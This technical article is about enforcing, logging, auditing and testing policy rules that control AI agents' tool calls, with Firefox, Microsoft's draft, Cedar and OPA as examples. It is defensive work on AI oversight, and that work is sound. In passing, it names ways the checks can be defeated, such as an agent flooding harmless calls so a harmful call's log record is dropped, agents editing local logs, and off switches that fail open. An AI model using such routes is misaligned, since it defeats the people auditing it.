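The most obvious test is `context has amount && context.amount > 1000`. It satisfies the validator but is false when the amount is missing, so the refund still goes through, now without an error to warn anyone. The author can instead write the limit as a requirement:

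```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless { context has amount && context.amount <= 1000 };
```

This version forbids every refund unless it has an amount of at most 1,000.

### Calls no rule covers

Even when every rule works, some calls match none of them. Cedar and SecureAuth's gateway deny such calls by default. But SecureAuth gives each new organization an "Allow all" rule so that agents work immediately, and the default denial has no effect until someone disables or deletes that rule.

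Firefox allows calls that no rule covers, and so does Microsoft's draft. In its new draft, OASIS strongly recommends denying them. It considers allowing them safe only in a closed environment, where every program writes its requests exactly as the policy expects. Otherwise, a different spelling of the same web address can keep a rule from matching and let the call through.

Firefox's engine comes close to a closed environment, because Mozilla writes the tools, the host code and the rules. The larger risk there is a new tool for which nobody writes a rule. Mozilla's guide advises authors to "deny by default", but the engine doesn't do this for them. One extra rule would:

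```json
{
  "id": "known-tools-only",
  "phase": "tool.execution",
  "enabled": true,
  "match": {},
  "conditions": [
    {
      "type": "matches",
      "value": "action.tool",
      "pattern": "^(get_page_content|run_search)$"
    }
  ],
  "effect": "deny",
  "onDeny": {
    "code": "UNKNOWN_TOOL",
    "reason": "No policy covers this tool"
  }
}
```

The empty `match` makes the rule apply to every action in this phase, including one without a tool name. The rule denies any tool that isn't in the pattern, and other rules can still deny the listed tools. Engineers would have to add each new tool to the pattern before agents could use it, which gives them a reason to consider what other rules the tool needs.

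In Microsoft's draft, an author can set the default to "deny" in the policy file, but this works only if the engine finds the file. When no policy is loaded, the draft requires an "allow" decision. An error while loading a file is a reason to deny, but a missing file causes no error. If a deployment script fails to copy the only policy file, the agent can use every tool.

When policies are stored in folders, an action's path may lie outside the configured root folder, perhaps because an attacker chose the path. The engine must then refuse to search for policies and return an empty list. This keeps an attacker from loading other rules, but the draft doesn't specify whether to allow or deny the call when the list is empty. An implementer who reused the rule for "no policy loaded" would allow the call, but the safe choice is to deny it.

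### When the engine itself fails

Microsoft's draft requires the engine to deny a call if it runs into an unexpected exception, and warns implementers never to change this. But the draft's rules for external engines, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, undermine this principle. If an external engine returns a result with an error message, Microsoft's engine must skip it and try the next one. If they all return errors, it must apply the default decision, even if that is "allow".

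The same outage, such as a timed-out connection to Cedar, can therefore lead to opposite decisions. If the connecting code throws an exception that nothing catches, the engine denies the call. If the code catches the exception and returns it as an error message, which is usually considered good practice, the engine may allow the call. Setting the default to "deny" makes the engine deny the call in both cases.

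In Firefox, an unexpected error during evaluation, such as an orchestrator failure while merging the ledgers, produces a denial with the code `EVALUATION_ERROR`. But `evaluate()` throws an exception instead of returning a decision if the session isn't registered or the envelope lacks a phase, an action or a context. According to Mozilla's tests, these cases indicate a mistake in the code that connects the browser to the engine, and an exception makes such mistakes easy to notice during testing.

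An exception can also replace a denial. After each evaluation, the orchestrator converts the action to JSON text for Firefox's performance profiler. If the action contains a reference to itself, the conversion fails, and the function throws that error instead of returning its decision. A call parsed from JSON can't contain itself, so this could happen only through a mistake in the host code that builds the action.

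The host has to treat every exception as a denial. A short wrapper is enough:

```js
async function mayRun(sessionId, envelope) {
  try {
    const decision = await orchestrator.evaluate(sessionId, envelope);
    return decision?.effect === "allow";
  } catch {
    return false;
  }
}
```

The wrapper runs a tool only if the effect is "allow", which makes it deny-biased in XACML's sense. This also protects against the common mistake of forgetting `await`, which leaves `decision` holding a promise that has no `effect`. The test for "allow" then fails and the tool doesn't run. If the wrapper only checked that the effect wasn't "deny", the same mistake would let every call run.

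Some designs fail open on purpose. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested "gates", small checks that read an airline's booking database before an agent changes a reservation. If a gate throws an exception, their program records the error and runs the call anyway, so that bugs in the gates don't block calls that the airline's policy permits.

That choice suits an experiment on how gates affect an agent's success, because otherwise a gate that crashed often would look strict. In a working airline system, a gate that crashed on unusual fare data would let through the cancellations it should stop. Failing open is easier to justify for harmless calls. A shop could let its agent look up opening hours while the policy engine is down, but keep refunds blocked or send them to a member of staff.

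### Off switches

Firefox has an emergency switch, the preference `browser.ml.security.enabled`, that makes the engine fail open when set to false, so calls go through unchecked. The orchestrator reads the preference at every call, so a change takes effect without a restart. If the preference isn't set, the checks stay on. As of August 2026, Mozilla's source still included a comment that the preference should remain true in production.

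With the checks off, the orchestrator returns "allow" with no explanation. It marks the bypass in its log, but the calling code can't distinguish the bypass from a real approval. The orchestrator also has a function that removes all rules for a phase. Calling it has the same effect as using the preference to turn off that phase's checks, except that the log entry gives the reason "No policies for phase" and doesn't mark a bypass.

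An off switch is useful when a faulty rule blocks legitimate work, but it's safer to disable only that rule. Firefox's `enabled` field can do this, although changing it requires a new build. SecureAuth lets administrators disable a single rule while the gateway is running. If the whole engine is faulty, the host can switch off the agent's tools instead of the checks. The user temporarily loses the agent's help, but the agent can't make unchecked calls.

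## Logging each decision so that it can be checked later

A decision log is useful for checking a past decision only if each record contains everything the engine used to make it. The check may come long after the decision, when a customer disputes a denied refund or an accountant finds a refund that should have been denied. By then the order's refund total, the account's status and even the rules may have changed.

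### What a record needs

A reviewer will want to know what the agent asked for, what the engine decided, which rule and policy version led to that decision, which facts the engine used, and whether the tool then ran. Suppose the support agent proposes a 250-dollar refund for an undamaged lamp, and the customer's account is under fraud review. The refund tool also takes a free-text note. A complete record might look like this:

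```json
{
  "decisionId": "support-2/20418",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:07:31.482Z",
  "request": {
    "sessionId": "s-771",
    "callId": "toolu_01",
    "user": "customer-5518",
    "phase": "tool.execution",
    "tool": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-2210",
      "amount": 250,
      "note": "[masked]"
    }
  },
  "facts": {
    "refundedOnOrder": 0,
    "arrivedDamaged": false,
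    "accountStatus": "under review"
  },
  "policy": {
    "version": "2026-12-01",
    "hash": "sha256:9f2c..."
  },
  "decision": {
    "effect": "deny",
    "basis": "rule",
    "ruleId": "refund-limit-per-order",
    "code": "REFUND_OVER_LIMIT"
  },
  "rules": [
    { "id": "refund-limit-per-order", "result": "deny" },
    { "id": "refund-ceiling", "result": "no denial" },
    { "id": "fraud-review", "result": "deny" }
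  ],
  "masked": ["/request/arguments/note"],
  "durationMs": 0.4,
  "error": null
}
```

The `decisionId` combines the name of the running engine with a serial number, so a gap in the numbers shows that a record was lost. The `callId` comes from the model's tool call and links the record to the conversation.

The `facts` field records the values the engine used. A link to the order would be less useful because it would show the current refund total, which may have changed since the decision. The `policy` field has a version and a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents), in case someone edits the rules and forgets to change the version. The `basis` field is "rule", "default", "error" or "off", so a reviewer can tell a call that passed the rules from one that the engine never checked.

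This record can't show whether the tool ran, because the engine writes it beforehand. Waiting until the tool finishes would be worse, since a crash in the middle of a payment would leave no record at all. The enforcement point therefore adds a short second record:

```json
{
  "decisionId": "support-2/20418",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:07:31.490Z",
  "outcome": "not run"
}
```

Other outcomes are "completed" and "failed". If a denial has the outcome "completed", the host ran the tool despite the denial. An outcome without a decision means a tool ran unchecked. An approval without an outcome probably means a crash, and someone should check whether the refund went through. The shop can find refunds that bypassed the host by comparing its log with the payment service's statements.

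Writing each record as JSON also makes records harder to forge. A tool call's arguments can contain an attacker's text, and in a plain text log, a line break in that text could start a fake record. JSON escapes line breaks inside strings, so each record stays on one line as long as the logger doesn't add line breaks for formatting.

### What Firefox and Microsoft's draft record

| What a reviewer wants to know | Firefox | Microsoft's draft |
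|---|---|---|
| What did the agent ask for? | The whole action, with session and request IDs | Only what the context snapshot contains |
| What did the engine decide? | Effect, code and reason | Action taken |
| Which rule decided? | Rule ID | Names of the policy and the rule |
| Which policy version applied? | Not recorded | Not required |
| What facts did the engine use? | A taint value and the number of trusted addresses | A snapshot of the context |
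| When was this, and how long did it take? | Duration only | Time, plus duration for external engines |
| Did the evaluation fail? | The error | An error flag |
| Were the checks off? | A bypass flag | Not required |
| Did the tool run? | Not recorded | An event for blocked calls only |

Mozilla calls its component a "security audit logger", but in the next line of the source it describes the output as for debugging and development. The messages go to the Browser Console and the terminal. In an earlier copy of the source file, Mozilla explained how to save these messages to a file by hand.

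The logger reports errors and denials at higher levels than approvals. Approvals appear only in debug output, as does the full event with all the fields in the table. According to Mozilla's *JavaScript Logging*, debug output in Firefox is generally off until someone enables it with a preference. When debug output is off, the log line for a denial contains the code, the reason and the duration, but not the tool or the address. Approvals are not logged, even when the engine approved a call only because someone had switched off the checks.

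Not keeping a permanent log is reasonable for a browser, because a record of every address the assistant tried to read would be a second browsing history. But a company that copies Firefox's engine needs its own logger so that it can still investigate an incident a week later.

It would also need to fix some of the fields. In an earlier copy of the source, Mozilla's function for creating a denial sets the rule ID to `block-unseen-links` unless the caller supplies another, which the spring 2026 evaluator doesn't do. Mozilla puts the real ID in a separate `details` field, next to the type of the failed condition. With only one rule, the two IDs match. If Mozilla added the rule `known-tools-only`, its denials would appear under `block-unseen-links` in a search by the main ID. Evaluation errors also get the ID `block-unseen-links`, although no rule caused them.

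The matching function for approvals takes no arguments, so unless Mozilla has changed this, it discards even notes such as "No policies for phase".

The number of trusted addresses in the ledger isn't enough to recheck a decision. If the engine denied `https://evil.com` when the ledger held two addresses, a reviewer can't confirm that `evil.com` wasn't one of them. A count of zero is ambiguous, because Mozilla's orchestrator also writes zero when it hasn't consulted the ledger, for instance when the checks are off. Logging the whole ledger would expose the user's open tabs, so it would be better to record whether the ledger contained each address in the call.

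The exceptions that `evaluate()` throws for invalid requests never reach the logger, so the host has to log these failures itself.

Microsoft's draft requires an audit entry for every decision, with a snapshot of the context. When the engine denies a call because of an unexpected exception, it must also log the stack trace, which shows where in the code the exception occurred. The required fields include the policy's name but not its version, so the entry records the version only if the host puts it in the context. Turning off the `log_all_calls` setting, which is on by default, seems to conflict with the requirement to log every decision.

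### Open Policy Agent's decision logs

Open Policy Agent (OPA), the engine for Rego, has one of the more complete log formats. OPA's *Decision Logs* lists the fields, including the query, the input, the result, the time and the client that sent the query. In one example, an application checks whether to allow a request for the page `/salary/bob`, and the record contains the request's method and path along with the result.

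Each record also gives the revision of the policy bundle, the package of rules OPA had loaded. When logging is on, OPA includes the record's ID in its reply to the application. An enforcement point can copy that ID into its own record of whether the tool ran.

Rego rules can call functions that contact servers during evaluation, so the input alone may not be enough to reproduce a decision. OPA can therefore store what these functions received and returned. But if a record becomes too large to upload, OPA removes this data and sends the rest, so the decisions that used the most outside data may be impossible to reproduce.

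### What first deny wins leaves out

In the sample record, two rules deny the refund. An engine that stops at the first denial, as Firefox's does, would log only `refund-limit-per-order`. The same would happen with every large refund to an account under review. After a few months, the log might show hardly any denials by `fraud-review`, and someone tidying up the policy might delete that rule. The next 60-dollar refund to an account under review would then go through.

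The log would also be misleading if the manager wanted to know how many more refunds a higher limit would allow, because a count of the denials by `refund-limit-per-order` would include refunds that `fraud-review` would still block.

The remedy is to test every rule and log all the results, as ai-tool-guard does. The `matchedRules` field in its records lists every matching rule, including those that didn't determine the decision. An empty list means that no rule matched. A `dryRun` flag distinguishes test decisions from real ones. PingOne Authorize, a commercial access control service, normally stops early, but Ping Identity's *Combining algorithms* describes an "Evaluate All" checkbox that makes it continue.

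The extra time spent checking the remaining rules after a denial matters mainly when conditions query a database or another service, as they can in ai-tool-guard, which tests its rules one at a time. If five rules each need a 40-millisecond lookup, a denial by the first rule takes 200 milliseconds instead of 40. The extra lookups may also send a customer's details to another service for a call that has already been denied.

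An engine can avoid the delay by returning the denial immediately and then testing the remaining rules against the same facts. It should log any error in this second pass without changing the decision. The second pass must also skip any rule that changes something when tested, such as one that uses up an approval.

### Why approvals belong in the log

The engine should log approvals as well as denials, even though approvals are far more common. If a refund causes a loss, the engine must have approved it or never checked it, so a log of denials alone would not include it.

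Suppose the tool name in a rule is misspelled as `issue_refunds`, so the rule never applies. A log of only denials would show no excessive refunds, just as it would if the agent had attempted none. If the log also included approvals, every refund would be listed with the basis "default" and no matching rule, and a weekly count of calls by tool and basis would make the mistake obvious. Only the approvals would show a series of small refunds that adds up to a large one, or calls that went through while the checks were off.

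The sample record takes up about a kilobyte. At 100,000 tool calls a day, an agent would produce about 100 megabytes of decision records daily, or 18 gigabytes in six months, before compression. Most companies can afford to store that much.

If there are still too many records, it's better to choose which ones to drop by which tool was called than by whether the call was approved. OPA lets an operator write rules for dropping records. One example in its documentation drops every approved request to a messaging system, which would leave out the calls that took effect. Another keeps only requests to delete or alter something, whether or not OPA approved them. A shop could similarly drop records of opening-hours lookups but keep those of every refund call.

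### Keeping secrets out of the log

Tool arguments can contain passwords, home addresses or entire emails. Denied calls may be especially sensitive. When the engine blocks a request for `https://attacker.example/collect?data=alice@example.com`, the log records the data the attacker was trying to steal. If the host sends its logs to an outside company, that company receives the data even though the request was blocked.

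Masking removes or overwrites sensitive fields before the record leaves the engine. In OPA, a separate policy receives the whole record and returns the paths of the fields to hide. The documentation's example removes `/input/password` from records about users. OPA then lists each removed path under `erased` and each overwritten one under `masked`, so a reader can tell a hidden value from one that never existed.

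OPA ignores a masking path that doesn't match any field. If someone misspells a path as `/input/pasword`, the password stays in the log and no error appears. It's safer to list the fields that the log may include and hide all others. A new argument then stays out of the log until someone decides that it's harmless.

The log must keep the values that the rules test, or nobody can recheck the decision. For the refund, those are the amount, the earlier refunds, the damage and the account's status. The log can omit the customer's note because no rule tests it. Logging is harder for `block-unseen-links` because the web address it tests may contain stolen data. The log could keep the site's name and replace the rest of the address with a hash.

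Since the same value always has the same hash, an investigator can see that ten calls used the same email address without seeing the address. But an ordinary hash doesn't protect values that are easy to guess. There are only 100 million eight-digit phone numbers, so a laptop can hash them all in minutes and look for a match. A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key isn't stored with the log.

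Because an investigator may sometimes need the original value, the host can encrypt it and keep it in a separate store that fewer people can open, and delete it sooner than the log. The log contains only a reference to it. Other diagnostic output needs the same care. For example, Mozilla's orchestrator writes the whole action, including its addresses, into Firefox's performance profile, which a user might attach to a bug report.

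### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Someone who wants to hide a refund may try to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including the previous record's hash in each new one:

```text
hash 1  =  H(start value + record 1)
hash 2  =  H(hash 1 + record 2)
hash 3  =  H(hash 2 + record 3)
```

`H` is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256. Even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different hash, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. Here is a chain of three records, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

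| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed a refund of 60 dollars | `0000` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | Allowed a refund of 10,000 dollars | `7c1e` | `b93a` |
| 3 | Denied a refund of 250 dollars | `b93a` | `41d0` |

Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 2 to 100 dollars. An auditor who recalculates the record's hash then gets, for example, `5f02` instead of `b93a`. If the employee also replaces record 2's hash with `5f02`, it no longer matches the previous hash stored in record 3. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 causes the same kind of mismatch.

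But if the employee cuts off record 3, the two remaining records still form a valid chain. The employee could also change record 2 and then recalculate every later hash, or replace the whole log with a new chain that starts from a false first record. An auditor who has only the log can't detect any of these changes.

The usual remedy is to copy the latest hash and the number of records to another system at regular intervals, for example every hour. The employee must not be able to change these copies. An auditor who has the copy with `41d0` and the number 3 can tell that someone has shortened or rebuilt the chain. Records written since the last copy remain vulnerable.

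A chain also can't show that a record was true when it was logged. If a compromised host reports that an order has had no earlier refunds when it has had several, the engine logs the false total, and every hash is still correct.

The auditor has to calculate the hashes from the exact text of the records. If a program rewrites a JSON record with its fields in a different order, the hash changes even though the meaning doesn't. Deleting a customer's details from an old record also breaks the chain, which is another reason to keep those details in a separate store.

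Microsoft's draft requires audit entries but no protection against later changes to them.

### Where to keep the log

An agent that can run shell commands may be able to edit any file its user account can write to, including a log. The records should therefore go to another machine or service, through an account that can add records but not change or delete them. An agent that takes over that account could send false records or stop sending them, but it couldn't change earlier ones. The engine can also send a short record every minute to confirm that it's still running, so that people can notice if the records stop.

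OPA can send its records to a remote server in batches. If the server doesn't accept a batch, OPA tries again after increasingly long delays. The application gets its answer before the records are sent, so a crash could destroy the records of calls that have already run. An operator can also limit how many records OPA keeps per second, and OPA discards the rest. This limit protects the log server from overload, but a manipulated agent might make a burst of harmless calls to exceed it, so that OPA discards the record of a harmful one.

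The host also needs a rule for when it can't write a record. Mozilla states in a comment in the logger's tests that logging failures shouldn't disrupt the security evaluation. But the orchestrator calls the logger inside the block that catches evaluation errors, so if the logger failed while recording an approval, the orchestrator would replace the approval with a denial and try to log the denial. If the logger failed again, `evaluate()` would throw an exception.

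Before issuing a refund, the host should wait for the log server to confirm the record, because a missing record could hide a theft. For a lookup of opening hours, the host can keep the record in memory and send it later.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirement would probably apply to a system that scores CVs for a recruiter but not to a shop's refund agent.

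Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

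These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The amended text on EUR-Lex sets two new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment.
- August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

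The same dates apply to deployers, the organizations that use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarizes their duties, which include keeping logs for at least six months. The period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for some systems. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can set a different period.

The duty covers only logs that the deployer controls. A company whose policy engine runs in a vendor's gateway should therefore find out who holds the decision log, how long the vendor keeps it, and whether the company can export it before the contract ends.

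## Testing and auditing a policy before and after release

A decision log reveals a faulty rule only after the rule has caused wrong decisions. Tests can find many of the same faults before release, without a model or live tools. A sensible order is to test each rule on invented calls, deliberately introduce errors into the rules to check whether those tests catch them, and then run the new policy on recorded calls. If the policy language permits it, a solver can also search for calls that nobody thought to test.

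### A table of calls for each rule

A table test is a list of calls with the expected decision for each, which a short loop sends to the engine. For `refund-limit-per-order`, which limits refunds to 100 dollars per order, the list might look like this:

| Amount | Earlier refunds | Expected | What the row tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | Deny | Just over the limit |
| 100 | 0 | Allow | Exactly at the limit |
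| 60 | 60 | Deny | Only the sum is too large |
| 40 | 60 | Allow | The sum is exactly at the limit |
| Missing | 0 | Deny | The model left out the amount |
| `null` | 0 | Deny | JavaScript would convert it to 0 |
| `""` | 0 | Deny | Empty text |
| `"60"` | 0 | Deny | Text instead of a number |
| -50 | 120 | Deny | A negative amount would lower the sum |
| 60 | Missing | Deny | The host's lookup failed |

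A test refund of 101 dollars exposes a 100-dollar limit mistyped as 1,000. A 10,000-dollar refund would miss the typo because the engine would deny it under either limit. The 100-dollar refund is a near miss, a permitted call as close as possible to a forbidden one, and its test fails if the rule is too strict. Another row should call a different tool, such as an order lookup, and expect "allow". This catches a rule with empty match criteria, which would deny every call without an amount.

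Each "deny" row should also name the rule that must deny the call. Otherwise, `fraud-review` might deny a test refund and hide a broken refund limit.

A program can also generate forbidden calls that closely resemble a permitted one. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a call that a benchmark task requires and changes its arguments by substituting a different file or account, leaving out an argument, giving a value the wrong type or increasing a value. This produced 10,471 tests from 97 tasks. In one task, the agent has to change a scheduled rent payment to 1,200, and the forbidden calls set the amount to 0, 0.01 or the text "12000.0".

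A policy should be tested on both correct and wrong calls. Progent, in which a language model writes JSON Schema rules for each task, allowed the correct call and all three wrong ones, so its policy would have passed a test with only the correct call. CaMeL, a defense that tracks where each value came from, denied all four, so its policy would have passed a test with only the wrong ones.

The labels on such tests need checking too. The benchmark's own grading code could confirm only 27% of these labels, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules for what a task needs.

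### What Firefox's tests cover

Three of Mozilla's test files contain 27 tests of the engine, all using the rule Firefox ships, `block-unseen-links`. Mozilla tests that the engine denies an address that isn't in the ledger. It also tests that the engine allows `https://example.com/page#section` when the ledger holds the same address without the fragment. Other tests send an empty list and the text `not-a-valid-url`. No test omits the list of addresses or replaces it with plain text. Both inputs, like an empty list, pass `allUrlsIn` without a ledger lookup, so two more tests would have exposed the gap.

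Tests can also make a risky choice harder to change. In one test, Mozilla requires the engine to allow a call in a phase called `unknown.phase`, so that engineers can add new phases without changing the policies. Anyone who made the engine deny unknown phases would have to change that test first.

In August 2026, Mozilla's source index showed coverage of 33% for the condition evaluator, 71% for the policy evaluator and 86% for the orchestrator. Coverage here is the share of lines tracked by the coverage tool that ran at least once, as Nicolas Qiu Guichard explains in *Code coverage data is now exclusively in Searchfox*, a mailing-list thread begun by Castelluccio (2026).

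The figure for the condition evaluator is probably low because the shipped rule has only one condition, of type `allUrlsIn`, so tests that use only this rule never reach the code for the other three types. This doesn't weaken `block-unseen-links`, but a new rule with `matches` or `noPatternInParams` would rely on code that the existing tests probably never run.

High test coverage can also be misleading. The logger has 100% coverage, but according to Mozilla, its tests check that logging operations finish without an error. They could all pass even if the logger recorded the wrong rule.

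Table tests help check whether the match criteria pick out the right calls and whether every path leads to a value. Both items are on the checklist in Mozilla's authorship guide and are hard to check by eye. The guide also includes a snippet for trying a rule by hand in the Browser Console, but it needs adapting because it passes only the envelope to `evaluate()`. Mozilla's tests first register a session and then pass its ID as well.

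A test of paths can miss errors if its sample calls are unrealistic. Mozilla's tests write the addresses directly into `action.urls`, so they would still pass if the host failed to move them there from the model's `url_list` argument. At least one test should start with a real tool call from the model and have the host build the envelope.

### Breaking a rule to test the tests

Mutation testing measures whether a set of tests would detect a fault. A program makes one small change to a rule, producing a "mutant", and reruns all the tests. If any test fails, the mutant has been detected. If they all pass, the tests could also miss the same mistake made by a human author.

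The program can be short. Here `rule` is the refund rule, and `allTestsPass` runs the table against whatever rule it receives:

```js
const changes = {
  "limit raised": r => { r.conditions[0].limit = 1000; },
  "earlier refunds ignored": r => { r.conditions[0].values.pop(); },
  "tool misspelled": r => { r.match["action.tool"] = "issue_refunds"; },
  "match emptied": r => { r.match = {}; },
  "deny changed to allow": r => { r.effect = "allow"; },
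  "action type ignored": r => { delete r.match["action.type"]; },
};

for (const [name, change] of Object.entries(changes)) {
  const mutant = structuredClone(rule);
  change(mutant);
  if (allTestsPass(mutant)) console.log(`Not noticed: ${name}`);
}
```

In an engine that works like Firefox's, the six mutants fare as follows:

| Change | Test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Limit raised to 1,000 | 101 dollars |
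| Earlier refunds ignored | 60 dollars after an earlier 60 |
| Tool name misspelled | 101 dollars |
| Match criteria emptied | The order lookup |
| "Deny" changed to "allow" | Any denied refund, but only if the test checks the code |
| Action type ignored | None |

If the table had contained only refunds on orders with no earlier refunds, the tests would have missed the second mutant, as well as a real rule that failed to add up the refunds on an order.

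In Mozilla's evaluator, an allow rule also denies a call when its condition fails, so a test that checks only the effect can't detect that a rule was changed from "deny" to "allow". Checking for the code `REFUND_OVER_LIMIT` detects the change, because the mutated policy returns `POLICY_CONDITION_FAILED` instead.

The last mutant, which removes the check on the action's type, may be harmless. If every request in this phase is a tool call, removing the check changes nothing, so no test could catch it. Someone has to read each surviving mutant and decide whether it needs a new test.

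The same exercise works on Firefox's own rule, `block-unseen-links`. If someone replaced its tool name with an asterisk, the rule would apply to every tool, but all 27 tests would still pass because none of them calls any tool except `get_page_content`.

Researchers have used this method on access rules for years. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes a set of standard changes, with one fault per mutant. These include swapping permissions and prohibitions, replacing one role with another, and adding a new rule to find out whether the tests cover the default decision. The reasoning, according to *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023), is that a test that can't distinguish a mutant from the original is less likely to detect a real fault.

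Mutation testing can also uncover faults in the checking software. *Text2NGAC* (2026) uses language models to extract access policies from text and then verifies the result. Its developers made 30 mutants for each of eight kinds of change and found a gap in their verifier that they had unknowingly shipped. The experiment took about 18 seconds per dataset on one processor.

Tests of whole agents are a poor substitute for testing the policy itself. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, made 1,084 mutants of ten agent workflows and tested them in 29,601 agent runs. In 177 of the mutants, an agent could make a call that the original workflow prohibited. Three test suites modeled on ordinary task benchmarks caught about half of these, and the best suite caught 56%. The removal of a restriction was the hardest change to detect, and the suites detected it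 only 19% to 28% of the time.

The reason is that an agent seldom tries a forbidden action, even when nothing stops it. A fourth suite, which attempted every forbidden call, caught every detectable mutant. This result was guaranteed, because a mutant counted as detectable only if one of this suite's tests could detect it, but the gap between this suite's score and the others' is still informative. Forbidden calls are easy to test with a policy engine, because a test can send the call straight to the engine without having to get a model to propose it.

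### Replaying recorded calls

Replaying a decision log tests a new policy on calls that agents actually made, whereas table tests contain only the calls that their author imagined. A program feeds the logged calls to the new policy, with the facts recorded at the time, without running any of the tools.

A replay test should run the logged tool calls through the old policy before the new one. The old policy should reproduce every logged decision. If it doesn't, either the log lacks something the engine used or the engine has changed. Until someone explains the mismatch, replaying the new policy is of little use.

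Suppose the shop now wants to allow refunds of up to 300 dollars for damaged goods, and replays 5,000 refund calls from November:

| Old decision | New decision | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | 4,700 |
| Deny | Deny | 240 |
| Deny | Allow | 57 |
| Allow | Deny | 3 |

Someone should read all 60 changed decisions. The 57 new approvals should be refunds on damaged goods, and any that isn't indicates a mistake. The three new denials are small refunds on orders with no damage status. The rule tests for damage first, and the missing status caused an error that stopped the evaluator before it checked the amount.

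ai-tool-guard has a function for this, `simulate()`, which takes a list of recorded calls and returns every decision along with the totals. In the documentation's example, the policy allows seven of ten calls, denies two and sends one for approval. Totals alone aren't enough for a comparison, because a policy that newly allows one dangerous call and newly blocks one harmless call leaves them unchanged. The format for recorded calls also has no field for the conversation, so `simulate()` can't faithfully replay a rule that requires approval after three failures in a session.

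Replays can also mislead when the log lacks data that the new policy needs. If the old policy never used an order's damage status, the log may not contain it, and the new rule will then deny calls because the data is missing. A replay should report those denials separately from real ones. Also, if the new policy denies a refund that the old one allowed, the recorded running total for the next refund on that order will be too high. A more careful replay recalculates the totals as it goes, but it still can't predict what the agent would have done after a denial.

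The log also contains few or no attacks, so a replay mostly shows how the policy affects everyday work. This makes replay good at finding rules that are too strict but much weaker at finding rules that are too loose.

After the replay, the host can check live calls against both policies for a week or two while enforcing only the old one. The log then contains both decisions for every call, including calls that depend on facts the host has only recently begun to record. Once the new policy is in force, a daily automated test can send a forbidden call to a harmless test tool through the whole program and raise an alarm if the tool runs.

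### Asking a solver about every possible call

Progent uses a solver to check whether an updated policy allows anything the old one did not, and Cedar's analysis tools can do the same for a policy that a person has edited. The solver either finds a request that only the new policy allows or proves that none exists.

The photo-sharing application in AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* is small enough to work through by hand. The original policy lets people view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPG file and not private. An engineer splits this into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, everyone may view PNG and JPG files, and nobody may view private files. A prohibition always wins in Cedar, so the two versions come down to this:

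```text
old  =  owner OR (image AND NOT private)
new  =  (owner OR image) AND NOT private
```

Suppose the new version allows a request that the old one denied. The photo can't be private, because the new version denies all private photos. The person can't be the owner, because the old version lets owners do everything. The new version must therefore have allowed the request because the photo is an image. But the old version also allows images that aren't private, so it couldn't have denied the request. The edit therefore allows no new requests.

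The old version allows people's requests to access their own private photos, but the new one denies them. AWS's tool reports the new version as "Less Permissive" for both viewing and commenting. When the engineer removes the general prohibition and attaches the exception for private photos to the rule about photos, the tool reports "Equivalent".

The tool has two other verdicts, "More Permissive" and "Incomparable". "Incomparable" means each version allows something the other denies, and a reviewer could easily miss the new permissions among the new restrictions.

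A solver can also check a policy against a fixed requirement because, as *AutoCedar* (2026) points out, many requirements can be written as Cedar policies. The shop could write its 300-dollar ceiling as a policy and have the solver check whether the ceiling permits everything that the real policy permits. If the exception for damaged goods checks only the new amount and ignores earlier refunds, the solver might return, as a counterexample, a 300-dollar refund on an order that has already had a 200-dollar refund. That request belongs in the rule's table of tests, so that the tests catch the mistake if it returns.

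*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five analyses that AWS uses. Two check whether a policy denies every request or allows every request. The other three compare two policies to check whether one permits everything the other does, whether they are equivalent, and whether they have no permitted request in common. On AWS's example applications, a typical query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications, such as a rule that had no effect because another already allowed the same requests.

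Torlak also proved in Lean that the analyses miss no violation and raise no false alarm, provided the solver is correct. AWS's older analyzer, Zelkova, runs about a billion times a day on the policies of AWS accounts but lacks the guarantee against false alarms.

Analyzing access policies in this way is a much older practice than AI agents. According to *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026), researchers have done it for two decades, beginning with tools like Margrave, which finds the effects of a change to an XACML policy.

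For rules in JSON, a team would have to write its own translation into formulas, as Shi and colleagues did for Progent. For small policies, it's simpler to test the cases in a loop. The photo rules depend on three yes-or-no facts, so a loop can try all eight cases under both versions. For amounts, it can try values on either side of every limit. That isn't a proof when a rule adds amounts together, but it finds many of the same mistakes.

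A solver can only compare a policy with another policy or with a written requirement. If the old policy allowed too much, an equivalent new one does too.

### How AWS tests Cedar's engine

All these methods depend on the engine applying its rules correctly. To test this for Cedar, AWS compares the production code, written in Rust, with the simpler Lean model behind its proofs. The part of the model that evaluates rules and makes decisions has 897 lines, while the Rust version has 4,877.

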